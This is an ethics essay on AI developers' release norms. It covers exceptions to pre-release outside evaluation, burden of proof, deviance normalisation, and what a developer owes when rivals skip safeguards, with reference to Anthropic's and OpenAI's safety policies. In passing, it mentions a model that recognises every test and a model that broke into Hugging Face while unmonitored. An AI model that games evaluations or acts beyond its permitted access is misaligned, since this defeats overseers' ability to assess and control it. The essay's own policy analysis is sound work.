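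An urgent fix for a flaw that criminals are exploiting can outweigh the norm of outside evaluation before release. Suppose the fix is in a successor model, and each day of waiting for it causes users 2 units of harm. A full 30-day evaluation would catch any new danger, but the delay would cause 60 units of harm. Releasing the model untested has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units, an expected harm of 20, so it looks better than a full evaluation. But if evaluators could catch half of such dangers in three days, a short test would reduce the expected harm to 16, with 6 from the delay and 10 from the remaining risk. If the developer could switch off the affected feature for a month, causing users 10 units of harm, it would not need to release early at all. An emergency therefore outweighs the norm only to the extent that milder measures can't deal with it. The norm keeps some force even after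 an early release, and evaluators should still examine the model because it remains untested.

Suppose a model passes its evaluation, and the developer then discovers that the training data included the test questions. The pass no longer gives people assurance that the model is safe enough to release. Nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, so there is nothing to weigh against the pass. Here the defeater removes a permission to release the model, rather than a duty, so the developer is back where it was before the evaluation and must have the model tested again.

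A duty can also lapse because the reason for it no longer applies, but a developer who claims this should have to show that the danger is gone, not just that the usual precaution doesn't work. An update that only changes the colour of a button, for example, needs no outside evaluation because it gives evaluators no new behaviour to examine. But if a model recognised every test, making outside evaluation pointless, the danger that made people want an evaluation would remain, and the developer would have to deal with it another way.

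### Presumptions in business ethics

Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Presume at Your Peril* (2025) gives two reasons for using presumptions in competition law. The main one is that they sum up a lot of past experience, as the per se rule against price fixing does. The other is that they save enforcers effort, a reason that more often supports rebuttable presumptions. People have too little experience with frontier AI to justify many irrebuttable ones. A better reason for putting the burden on developers is that they know more about their models than any challenger would.

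In their 1999 book, Donaldson and Dunfee used a rebuttable presumption to identify hypernorms. If several kinds of evidence, such as industry standards and the laws of many countries, support a principle, a manager should presume that it is a hypernorm unless there is evidence to the contrary. Only the principle's status as a hypernorm is presumptive. A manager can dispute that status, but a hypernorm overrides any industry norm that conflicts with it. One of their three kinds of counter-evidence, a conflict with a widely recognised human right, blurs this distinction. Such a conflict is a reason to make an exception in that case rather than to doubt that the principle is universal.

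Donaldson and Dunfee also left unclear how much it takes to rebut the presumption. Scherer discusses their example of market researchers who don't tell consumers that a company has hired them. Truthfulness has broad support in philosophy, religion and law, yet Donaldson and Dunfee decided it was not a hypernorm that had to apply in market research. They called reaching such decisions "relatively easy and noncontroversial", but Scherer thinks it depends heavily on personal judgement. A developer could exploit the same gap by agreeing that people deserve to know about dangers and then deciding for itself that its case is different.

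In *Principles of Managerial Moral Responsibility*, Soule, Hedahl and Dienhart (2009) asked what adequate moral guidance for managers would have to provide, and concluded that substantive hypernorms were "flawed beyond repair". They proposed replacing these hypernorms entirely with five prima facie moral principles, hoping to make Donaldson and Dunfee's theory more coherent and useful.

Prima facie principles are most clearly useful when two of them conflict. For example, honesty conflicts with the protection of life when a developer's full report would reveal how to make a pathogen. Unlike hypernorms, which can't override each other, a prima facie principle can give way in one case and still apply in the next. The developer could leave the method out of its report, but it would still have to say that it had left something out.

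The disadvantage of presumptive norms is that a strong enough reason could in theory override any of them, even a norm against racial discrimination. Some norms should probably stay absolute. A ban on lying to whoever reviews exceptions is a good candidate, because reviewers can't judge a developer's reasons if the developer might be justified in lying about them.

Some philosophers, called particularists, doubt that moral principles can guide anyone. In *Understanding the Role of Moral Principles in Business Ethics*, Smith and Dubbink (2011) reply to two particularist objections, that principles are too incomplete to settle hard cases and that people don't reason from principles at all. Drawing on Kant, Smith and Dubbink argue that justifying a principle is different from applying it. For example, managers everywhere may have a duty to remove foreseeable risks to their employees where feasible,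 but what is feasible depends on a company's technology and finances. Similarly, a norm of outside evaluation doesn't settle whether an old model with a new safety filter counts as a new model. Someone has to judge that, as particularists would insist. But competitors have an extra reason to want principles, because every developer is likely to think its own case is special.

### Why the burden of proof matters

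When most requests for exceptions to a norm are unsound, the reviewer's success in rejecting unsound requests matters more than it first appears. Suppose developers request 1,000 exceptions, of which only 100 are sound, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound requests and 20% of the unsound ones. The reviewer then grants 90 sound exceptions and 180 unsound ones, so only a third of those granted are sound. If the reviewer accepted just 2% of the unsound requests, only 18 unsound exceptions would get through, and about 83% of those granted would be sound.

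Better evidence would help the reviewer to do this. Moving the burden of proof can achieve much of the same improvement without better evidence, but at a price. Suppose the evidence looks like this to the reviewer:

| Evidence for the exception | Sound claims | Unsound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 60% | 2% |
| Unclear | 30% | 18% |
| Unconvincing | 10% | 80% |

If the reviewer has to prove that a claim is unsound, unclear claims succeed, and the reviewer accepts 90% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones. If the developer has to prove that its claim is sound, unclear claims fail, and the reviewer accepts 60% of sound claims and 2% of unsound ones. About 77% of the exceptions granted under this second rule are sound.

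When the burden is on the developer, the reviewer turns down 40 sound claims instead of 10 but accepts 162 fewer unsound ones. Putting the burden there is therefore better unless wrongly refusing an exception does more than 5.4 times as much harm as wrongly granting one. That could happen if hospitals are under attack and need a fix within hours. Developers might reasonably agree to a lighter burden for a brief emergency release than for a permanent one. However, the calculation leaves out the additional bad claims that a lenient reviewer will attract.

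### Comply or explain, and the presumption of conformity

One model in existing regulation for handling departures from a norm is "comply or explain". Britain's corporate governance code for listed companies, which grew out of the Cadbury Committee's 1992 report, uses it. Under the code, for example, a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company. A company may make the appointment anyway, but it has to publish its reasons. No official has to approve those reasons, but shareholders who find them unconvincing can vote against the directors.

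A company therefore has to give a reason but does not have to prove it. This can work when the people reading the explanation would suffer from a bad decision and can do something about it. A developer's shareholders might welcome an early release, while most of the people it puts at risk have no vote.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but a developer of general-purpose models that follows neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code of practice must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way, rather than just publish an explanation.

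The presumption also protects a developer that faithfully follows a poor standard, at least until someone discovers the problem. The developer will often discover it first, so a norm on the European model should withdraw this protection from a developer that knew the standard missed a danger and kept quiet. For releases before evaluation, developers could combine the two models by requiring a company to persuade a reviewer in advance and publish its reasons afterwards.

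### Whether exceptions wear a norm away

Even well-reviewed exceptions might gradually destroy a norm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are prone to a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan identified in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. People depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal.

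On the night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals in its booster rockets could fail in the cold. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch. The burden of proof gradually reversed, until those who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe, when before someone had to show that it was safe.

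Barkett and colleagues attribute this and similar failures to four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organisations where warnings don't reach the people who decide, and overseers who lose their independence. They think all four are present in AI development.

Exceptions that cause no disaster can create false confidence. Suppose each release without an evaluation has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Ten such releases would all avoid one about 82% of the time, compared with about 99% if the chance were only 0.1%. Ten exceptions without a disaster therefore raise the odds that the risk is 0.1% rather than 2% by a factor of only about 1.2, although a company might feel far more confident than that.

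Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the disasters do not show how often this kind of drift ends badly, because they chose thoroughly investigated failures and so left out organisations that made exceptions without an accident. They also accept that AI companies may revise their safety policies because they have learned something. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new information about safety, which would indicate learning, or competitive events, which would indicate drift. On this test, developers that made their promises to pause conditional on what competitors do look more like they are drifting, but there have been too few revisions to be sure.

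The disasters don't support absolute rules either. The operators at Three Mile Island had formal procedures, but they had grown used to handling small problems with informal workarounds, and their practice had moved far from the rules. If developers banned every early release, they would probably find workarounds too, such as calling a new model an update, whereas an openly granted exception would at least leave a record.

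An exception to a norm covers one case, and developers need to prevent it from turning into an amendment, which changes the norm for everyone. The normalisation of deviance in effect amends a norm without anyone deciding to. To prevent this, developers could agree that a past exception never counts as evidence for a new one, and that a third exception on the same grounds triggers a review of the norm. Barkett and colleagues similarly want each new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety, no matter how uneventful the last generation was.

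### Whether rules outlast their evidence

Norms can also last too long. In 1985 American regulators permanently barred men from giving blood if they had had sex with another man since 1977. Tests for HIV were new and could miss recent infections. The tests improved greatly during the 1990s, but the ban stayed in place until 2015. An AI norm could become outdated much faster, for example if developers based a threshold on a test that turned out to have little to do with danger.

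The AI Act combines exceptions, which give some relief from an outdated norm, with a power to amend the norm. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. A developer can argue that its model is exceptional and doesn't pose the risks that justify those duties. The Commission can also change the threshold as the technology develops. Without that power, every developer with a harmless model above an outdated threshold would have to make the same argument.

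A norm with an expiry date needs a rule for what happens if developers can't agree on a replacement. If the norm lapses, a developer that wants to get rid of it only has to drag out the talks. If it continues until everyone agrees to drop it, one cautious developer can keep a useless norm in place indefinitely. It would be better to keep the norm in force, have an independent body review it by a fixed date, and let that body relax it without unanimous consent. The body should require positive evidence that the danger is smaller than people had thought, not just the absence of a disaster so far. Such evidence could come from laboratory trials in which models above the threshold gave novices no useful help.

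### What an exception clause must state

The clause has to name who decides. If that person answers to the executives who want to release the model, the pressure that produced the request will also affect the decision. Barkett and colleagues recommend that the authority to halt a release be independent of the authority to ship it. For an urgent fix, the decision-maker also has to be available within hours, so developers should choose a person or a small panel before any emergency.

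The norm must also specify what proof an exception requires. For a security fix, the developer should have to show that attackers are using the flaw, that the new model closes it, and that no milder measure would be enough. Staff who disagree should be able to object in writing and get a written answer, which Barkett and colleagues also recommend. If the evidence is unclear, the norm stands, unless developers have agreed on a lower standard of proof for short emergencies.

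The clause should specify **how long** the exception lasts. For example, it could allow an early release for 30 days while evaluators test the model. The developer would have to withdraw the model if it failed, or if the tests weren't finished when the 30 days ended. This kind of exception should not cover models with published weights, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't withdraw them.

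Finally, the norm has to specify **who is told** about an exception. The evaluators and the users at risk need to know at once. The public should get the reasons too, although the developer may have to hold back technical details until users are safe. Rivals need to know that a reviewer granted an exception and when it ends, but not the developer's release plans, since sharing those could create problems under competition law. If rivals heard only that the model had gone on sale without an evaluation, they would probably conclude that the developer had cheated, and might release their own models early.

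## What a developer owes when its rivals do not comply

Sometimes a developer suspected of breaking the norm has in fact broken it, and the others must then decide whether the norm still binds them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written part of an answer into their safety policies.

### What the policies say about rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment and included an appendix on competitors. The July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers could no longer do useful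 safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping its current protections against people with basic technical training who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

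The appendix contains two commitments to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
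- If Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival. The policy then mainly requires Anthropic to explain its decision. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that others impose anyway, it must report how its safeguards compare with theirs, what good continuing would do, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it has not promised to pause in this situation.

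Under a clause dating from April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides on safeguards and a board committee oversees those decisions.

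The two policies place the burden of proof differently. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful. So if nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place and Anthropic's duty to delay does not apply. On this point OpenAI's clause is more cautious, although it covers a narrower situation.

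OpenAI's clause may soon change. The company announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dates from 2023 and no longer fits its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

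People still dispute how much Anthropic gave up in February. An advocate of the change pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned, in earlier versions of the policy, that it might revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change. The commenter has the stronger argument, because a company that reserves the right to withdraw a promise still has to keep the promise until it withdraws it.

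Anthropic also had a more practical reason. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave the company a motive not to find that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because that finding could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy creates a similar temptation, since Anthropic may have to delay if it finds that it has a significant lead.

### The replacement argument

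Both clauses rely on an argument that a careful developer could put like this:

1. If a careful developer stops, a less careful one will take its place.
2. The public will then face at least as much risk as if the careful developer had continued.
3. A developer may continue with risky work if stopping would not reduce the risk to the public.
4. So the careful developer may continue.

The first premise is probably true, but a rival would need time to replace a developer that stopped. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival would reach the same capability three months later, stopping would still give hospitals and banks three more months to repair their software.

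Rivals' speed also depends partly on the careful developer, though the premise treats it as fixed. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals have to keep up with that pace. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too.

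A prediction that rivals will not comply can be self-fulfilling. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused because, as Lawfare observes, none could be confident that the others would follow. Each lab may have been right that the others would not pause, but only because they were reasoning the same way. Each may also, Lawfare adds, believe itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should be the one to keep going, but they cannot all be right.

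### Whether the added risk is small

Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and criminals need only one of them to attack a power grid. The chance of an attack this year is 10% whether one, two or all three models are on sale. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, but if all three withdrew, the risk would fall to zero. The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to argue that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

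A second dangerous model usually adds to the risk, because it reaches more people or succeeds where the first one fails. If it raises the chance of an attack that would kill 1,000 people from 10% to 12%, it adds 20 expected deaths. The developer cannot excuse these by calling the increase small compared with the existing risk, just as a factory could not excuse 20 deaths by pointing out that its neighbours had already caused 100.

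A rival's conduct matters more for some safeguards than for others. Securing a model's weights protects that model from theft whatever other companies do, but slowing down to give society time to prepare may achieve little if another company reaches the same capability without slowing down. A careless rival therefore weakens the case for slowing down much more than the case for ordinary safeguards. It could remove the case for a particular safeguard, for example by publishing the weights of a model with exactly the same dangerous skill, but that would justify relaxing only the safeguard against that skill.

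Amodei goes further than the second premise. He claims that a company like Anthropic can leave the overall risk lower than if it did not exist, because others can adopt its safety methods, imitate its practices and learn from its analyses of risk. This may be true, but nobody can check by observing the industry without Anthropic. Even if it is true, it supports staying in the industry more than it supports keeping up with the fastest company. Amodei writes that the "Race to the Top" still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

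Under both policies, the developer itself judges how much risk it adds, which requires estimating how dangerous its own model is, how dangerous the rival's is and how soon the rival would catch up. It has a commercial motive to err toward estimates that make the added risk look small. It can also make honest mistakes. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI knows much less about its competitors' models, so it could misjudge those even more easily.

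Clauses about rivals can spread one company's mistake to the rest. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, but each of five developers has a 20% chance of judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic party tends to decide for everybody when any one party can act alone. If the other four developers may then lower their own safeguards, one company's error can weaken safeguards at all five. An outside evaluator should therefore at least confirm that the rival's model is as dangerous as the developer claims, and that the developer's own release would add little.

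### Whether making no difference is an excuse

Even if stopping would make no difference, the third premise still needs a defence. In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work and hears of a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more of it. On a utilitarian view, which judges acts by their total consequences, George should clearly accept. Williams thought this view missed the special responsibility each person has for what they do themselves.

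A defender of AI developers could reply that George's job is to make weapons, whereas a developer makes something mostly useful with dangerous side effects. This difference makes the case for continuing stronger than George's. But the third premise still fails in its general form. It would also allow a looter to take a television from a shop that others were certain to empty, even though the looter would still owe the shopkeeper for it.

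The premise would also excuse nearly every developer. One with mediocre safeguards could cite a rival with poor safeguards, which could cite a rival with none. Only the least careful developer would have no such excuse, and it is the least likely to follow a norm.

### The market failures approach

The replacement argument assumes that a developer's duty depends on what its rivals do. The philosopher Joseph Heath's theory of business ethics, which he calls the market failures approach, does not start from that assumption. He sets out the theory mainly in the collection *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014).

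Heath argues that societies let companies pursue profit because competition for profit, under the right conditions, leads to efficient results, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The conditions include that buyers know what they are buying and that companies bear the cost of the harm they do to others. When a condition fails, a company can make money without serving the purpose that justifies profit-seeking. Heath concludes that companies should not take such profits, even if the law allows them.

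A paint factory, for example, may save money by emptying solvents into a river where no regulation forbids it. The paint is no better, and it is cheaper to make only because people downstream bear the harm. The law can't forbid every such case, since legislators are slow, enforcement is expensive, and companies know things regulators don't. Heath thinks ethics should cover much of what the law misses.

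Buyers of an unsafe AI model don't know what they are buying, and outsiders bear much of the harm. So on Heath's approach, a developer that saves money by skipping safeguards is in the same position as the paint factory. Unlike in Donaldson and Dunfee's theory, its duty to install them doesn't depend on a contract, industry custom or anyone's consent. Under Heath's principles, companies also should not oppose regulation that would correct a market failure, and they should not erect barriers against new competitors. A developer that called for safety rules to exclude smaller rivals would break the second of these principles.

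Wayne Norman reached a related view in a 2011 article on business ethics as self-regulation. He noticed that scholars usually justify regulations and duties beyond the law in different ways, and suggested using the principles behind good regulation for both. A developer could then ask which rule a well-informed regulator would write, and follow it before any regulator had. For a model that can help people attack hospitals, the rule would surely require safeguards. One difficulty is that a regulator's rule would apply to every company, and a developer that follows it alone has no assurance that its rivals will take on the same burden.

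### Heath on competitive pressure

Heath acknowledges that cost. He regards a market as a staged competition, somewhat like a sport, in which companies may treat one another in ways that would be unkind elsewhere. A developer that wins a rival's customers with a better product owes the rival no apology, even if the rival has to dismiss staff. The pressure is useful because it benefits customers, but it also rewards companies for cutting corners, which the rules of the competition are meant to prevent.

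In a 2008 article on business crime, Heath discusses "everyone else is doing it" as one of the excuses people use to set aside rules they otherwise accept. He draws on the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who noted that such excuses often stretch a legitimate defence too far. Appeals to competitive pressure can do the same. A developer has a serious argument if holding back would not protect the public, but it stretches that argument too far if holding back would only lose it a few customers.

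The best-known objection to Heath draws on the economic theory of the second best, which holds that if a market has several failures, correcting only one can make the outcome worse. Etye Steinberg argued in 2017 that Heath's approach therefore gives no clear guidance in the real world, where the conditions for efficiency never all hold. Applied to AI, the objection is a more careful version of the replacement argument.

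Suppose 100 companies use a developer's model, and with its present safeguards each company causes 2 units of harm to outsiders, for a total of 200. Stricter safeguards would halve the harm per company, but they would also slow the model, and half the companies would switch to a rival's model, with which each would cause 5 units. The total would rise to 50 × 1 + 50 × 5 = 300. Stricter safeguards would reduce the total only if fewer than a quarter of the companies left.

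So the objection can justify stopping short of the strictest safeguards, but it doesn't justify copying the rival, since that would cause 500 units of harm. The developer would also need to know how many customers would leave. It could find out by trying the stricter safeguards for a while, or by offering them first to customers who have little reason to switch.

Abraham Singer objects that Heath puts efficiency at the centre of his approach and says too little about justice. If an AI model makes wealthy customers much richer and exposes poor towns to attacks on their water supply, regulators who add up gains and losses might find that the gains are larger. Heath could reply that the towns are worse off, so the result is not an improvement for everyone. But almost any useful technology harms somebody a little, so a company has to allow some uncompensated risk, and it can't use efficiency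 to decide how to share that risk fairly.

### What the people at risk could reject

Contractualism, as T. M. Scanlon developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), addresses fairness more directly. An act is wrong, on his account, if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Each person can object to a principle because of what it would do to them, and a principle fails if someone has a stronger objection to it than anyone has to the alternatives. Unlike a contract among developers, this test counts the objections of the people who live downstream of the water system.

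A patient in a hospital that criminals might attack has a strong objection to letting a developer impose any risk that its rivals would impose anyway. This principle sets no limit on the risk, and if every developer relies on it, each can cite the others and nobody has to protect the patient. Developers would object to a stricter principle because they would lose money and market share, which is a real burden but usually a lighter one than the patient's.

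The patient would find it harder to reject every principle that takes rivals into account. If a strict principle required a developer to stop even when stopping would protect nobody, the developer could object that it would bear a large loss for no one's benefit. Contractualists usually judge a principle by imagining that everyone follows it. The strict principle looks better under that assumption than it does when one company is sure to ignore it.

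Contractualists also disagree about how to treat small risks. Some, such as Johann Frick, weigh each person's objection by their prospects before anyone is harmed. If a model gives everyone a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a life-saving treatment, each person may have good reason to accept the risk. Others weigh the objections of those who actually die, and think these are no weaker because nobody could have predicted who would die. On either view, a developer needs to show that the people it puts at risk have reason to accept that risk, and a rival's imposing a similar risk doesn't show this.

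A principle between the two extremes would be harder to reject. It would let a developer adjust its safeguards in response to a careless rival only if an independent assessor agreed that this would not noticeably increase anyone's risk, and if the developer kept every safeguard that still protected people. OpenAI's clause is fairly close to this principle. The main difference is that it does not require an independent assessor.

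### Three developers, one of which defects

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have each finished a model that can help criminals break into hospital networks. They share a norm against releasing such a model before its safeguards pass an outside test, which will take six months. C releases its model immediately, without the safeguards. This creates a 10% chance of a serious attack on hospitals over the next year, spread evenly over the months. A and B would each add two percentage points to that chance by releasing without safeguards, and practically nothing by releasing with them. B will do whatever A does.

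| A's response | Chance of a serious attack within the year |
|---|---|
| Match C | 14% |
| Hold firm until the safeguards pass | 10% |
| Hold firm for six weeks, then release without safeguards | about 13.5% |
| Hold firm for six weeks and release with safeguards that stop three quarters of the misuse | about 10.9% |
| Release without safeguards while pressing for a binding rule, with a 30% chance of success | about 11.9% |

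The last row assumes the rule would take all three unsafe models off the market after six months. The numbers are invented, and they don't include what A loses with each response.

**Matching C** has the least support. The replacement argument would justify it only if A and B added no risk, but together they add four points. Heath and Norman would reject it because A would profit by exposing hospitals to harm, and the patients could reject a principle that allowed it. Even under Donaldson and Dunfee's theory, the norm might bind A, since two of the three developers comply with it until A and B give up. Matching C would punish C, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it would also harm the hospitals. A could first criticise C publicly and report it to regulators.

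Under Heath's approach, Norman's and contractualism, A has good reason to keep its safeguards, since they protect hospitals from misuse of its own model even while C's remains on sale. The difficulty is the cost. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* imagines Anthropic delaying a dangerous model while it has a two-month lead, losing perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day, and probably choosing the cheapest fixes under pressure. If A went out of business, C could hire its staff and take over its customers, and the risk next year might be higher than if A had compromised.

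Investors don't always react that way. On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, the company announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. One day's trading isn't enough to conclude that investors rewarded caution, and Anthropic wasn't responding to a rival that had just taken its customers. But the announcement didn't cause the collapse that the scenario describes.

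That delay is also an example of **holding firm for a stated period**. Amodei said Anthropic wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

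If A waits six weeks and then makes an unsafe release, the risk is only about half a percentage point lower than if it had matched C at once. Most of the benefit of waiting comes from what A does in those weeks. If it finishes the most important safeguards, the risk falls almost to the level of holding firm. The wait also gives C time to withdraw its model and regulators time to act. If holding firm indefinitely would ruin A, a presumptive norm supports this response better than the other norms do, because A keeps to the norm while it gathers the evidence for an exception. But A should say in advance what would justify a release at the end, because if it commits only to waiting six weeks, C can simply wait for them to pass.

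The case for **continuing while pressing for a binding rule** is that A needs to remain a leading company to influence legislators. This is close to Anthropic's general strategy. In November, Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. A utilitarian could support this response if the rule were likely enough to pass and A's influence depended on releasing its model.

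In A's case the influence would have to be very large. A can also press for the rule without releasing unsafely. Suppose this left it with only a 10% chance of success, because legislators pay less attention to a company that is falling behind. The expected risk would be 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.5%. An unsafe release would do better only if it raised the chance of getting the rule above about 64%, and few companies could claim that much influence over a legislature.

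A adds much less risk if it continues with effective safeguards and gives up only some of the extra time it wanted, so even a modest gain in influence could justify continuing. A conscientious developer could most plausibly defend this version, especially for a pacing rule that protects few people unless its rivals also follow it. A would still have to support a rule that applied to A itself, including when the rule would stop A's next release and let C catch up.
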